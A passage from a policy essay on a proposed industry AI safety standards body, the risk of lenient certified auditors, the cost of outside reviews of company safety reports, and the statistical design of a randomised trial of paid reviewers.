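The companies' current plan lacks government supervision. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support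 in the White House (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story. The working group has discussed METR's Barnes and new OpenAI board member Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though it may not have approached everyone on its list.

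Certification would give the three companies some influence over their auditors. An auditor that loses its certificate loses its clients, and those clients would fund the body that decides who is certified. Rivalry offers some protection, since Google might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI. But the same auditor may review Google next, so all three companies have a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

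Even so, an industry body could fix one weakness of grants cheaply by making every member publish a reply to each review within, say, 30 days. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), would go further and make companies fix the deficiencies outsiders find. Bogen argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without such tools. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht says would require leading companies to host outside evaluators. If a law like that also stopped companies from choosing their own auditors, the industry body would become much more like the levy-funded pool.

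### What it would cost

Here is a rough estimate for a year of reviews by public readers and by teams with access. The size of an access team and how long it works are taken from Apollo Research's pilot. All the other figures are assumptions.

| | Public readers | Teams with access |
|---|---|---|
| Work per review | 80 hours | 6 people for 4 months |
| Rate, including overheads | $150 an hour | $400,000 per person a year |
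| Cost per review | $12,000 | $800,000 |
| Reviews a year | 120 (40 reports, 3 readers each) | 8 (one for each of 8 companies) |
| Total | $1.4 million | $6.4 million |

The 80 hours allow about a week to read a report of some 200 pages against a checklist, and another week to compare it with earlier reports, write up the findings and deal with the company's objections. The $800,000 is between Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their first two levels of audit, so it is probably about right.

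Adding 25% for coordination and security brings the total to just under $10 million. Security matters because reviewers with access hold other people's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. The estimate assumes that companies keep supplying free use of their models. METR used about $400,000 worth in its investigation of OpenAI, and paying for that much use eight times would add $3.2 million.

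If the reading took twice as long and cost twice as much per hour, the total would be about $15 million. That is still less than Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI. A 0.1% levy on one company's turnover of $20 billion would raise $20 million.

Finding the people would be harder. The plan needs about six full-time readers and the equivalent of 16 full-time staff with access. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide working on the most capable AI. The companies under review can offer higher pay than any of these organisations.

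A funder should also stop adding readers fairly early. In the earlier example, a report has 100 omissions, and half of the visible ones are hard to spot. The second and third readers together find 16 more omissions for $24,000, or $1,500 each. The eleventh through twentieth readers together find six more for $120,000, or $20,000 each. By then the money would do more good if it helped fund a team with access.

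### A trial

Funders could test whether extra reviewers make reports more complete by randomising the number assigned to each report. Before each release, the organisers would draw a number (zero, one, three or six) and publicly announce that this many paid reviewers will examine the report. The company needs to hear this early enough to act on it. Since companies keep their release dates secret, the organisers could draw the number for a company's next report as soon as the previous one appears.

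Two scorers who don't know how many paid reviewers each report was assigned would then rate its first published version against a fixed checklist. They should use the first version because the trial is meant to test whether companies write more when they expect scrutiny. A second score three months later would show how much the companies added after the reviews came out. The organisers couldn't stop bloggers from reading the reports in the "zero" group, so the trial would measure the effect of adding paid reviewers to the usual ones.

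A company could score well just by working through the checklist. To detect this, the organisers could publish half of the items and keep the other half sealed until the trial ends. If scores rose only on the published half, the company would have been preparing for the items it could see. The organisers should also register their method of analysis before the first draw, which would prevent some of the arguments that followed the short-selling pilot.

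The trial needs 80 reports, 20 in each of the four groups, which would take two years at 40 reports a year. The 200 reviews would cost $2.4 million. Paying two scorers to spend 20 hours each on every report would add about $0.5 million.

### What the trial could detect

The weakness of this design is its small sample. With *n* reports in each of two groups, the smallest effect the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For *n* = 20, this is about 0.9 standard deviations.

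Suppose checklist scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An effect of 0.9 standard deviations is about 13 points, or three extra items on a checklist of 23. Six reviewers might well achieve that if companies were leaving out things that are easy to add, such as an example question. But when companies lost an analyst, the effect on their accounts was only about 0.12 standard deviations. The trial would almost certainly miss an effect of that size. If it found no difference between two groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to +0.6, so the result would be a poor reason to stop paying for reviewers.

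The calculation also treats every report as independent, but the same team often writes all of a company's reports from the same template. Suppose the organisers assign whole companies to groups, with five companies per group and four reports per company, and reports from the same company have a correlation of 0.5. Then the 20 reports in each group contain only as much information as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent ones, and the smallest detectable effect rises to 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four such groups would also need 20 companies, which is more than publish detailed safety reports.

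Drawing a new number of reviewers for each report, as proposed above, avoids this. The organisers can then compare reports from the same company, which would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.6, assuming the same correlation. But a company that improves its template because it expects six reviewers in June will probably still use that template in September, when it expects none. Reports with no reviewers would therefore improve too, and the trial would understate the reviewers' effect.

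Dropping the groups with one and three reviewers would also help. With 40 reports in each of the two remaining groups, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.6 even without comparing each company with itself. However, it could no longer show whether six reviewers achieve more than three.

A more promising change is to assign paid reviewers to individual chapters. If 40 reports have six comparable chapters each, assigning reviewers to a random half of the 240 chapters could allow the trial to detect an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations within a year. Companies might move staff from chapters without paid reviewers to chapters with them, which would make the reviewers look more effective than they are. The organisers could check for this by assigning no paid reviewers to some reports and comparing their scores with those of the chapters without paid reviewers in other reports.

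None of these versions would catch a test that a company never mentioned. To catch one, the organisers would need a team with access to the companies' internal records to check a random sample of the reports against them. At $800,000 a visit, ten such checks would cost more than twice as much as the rest of the trial.
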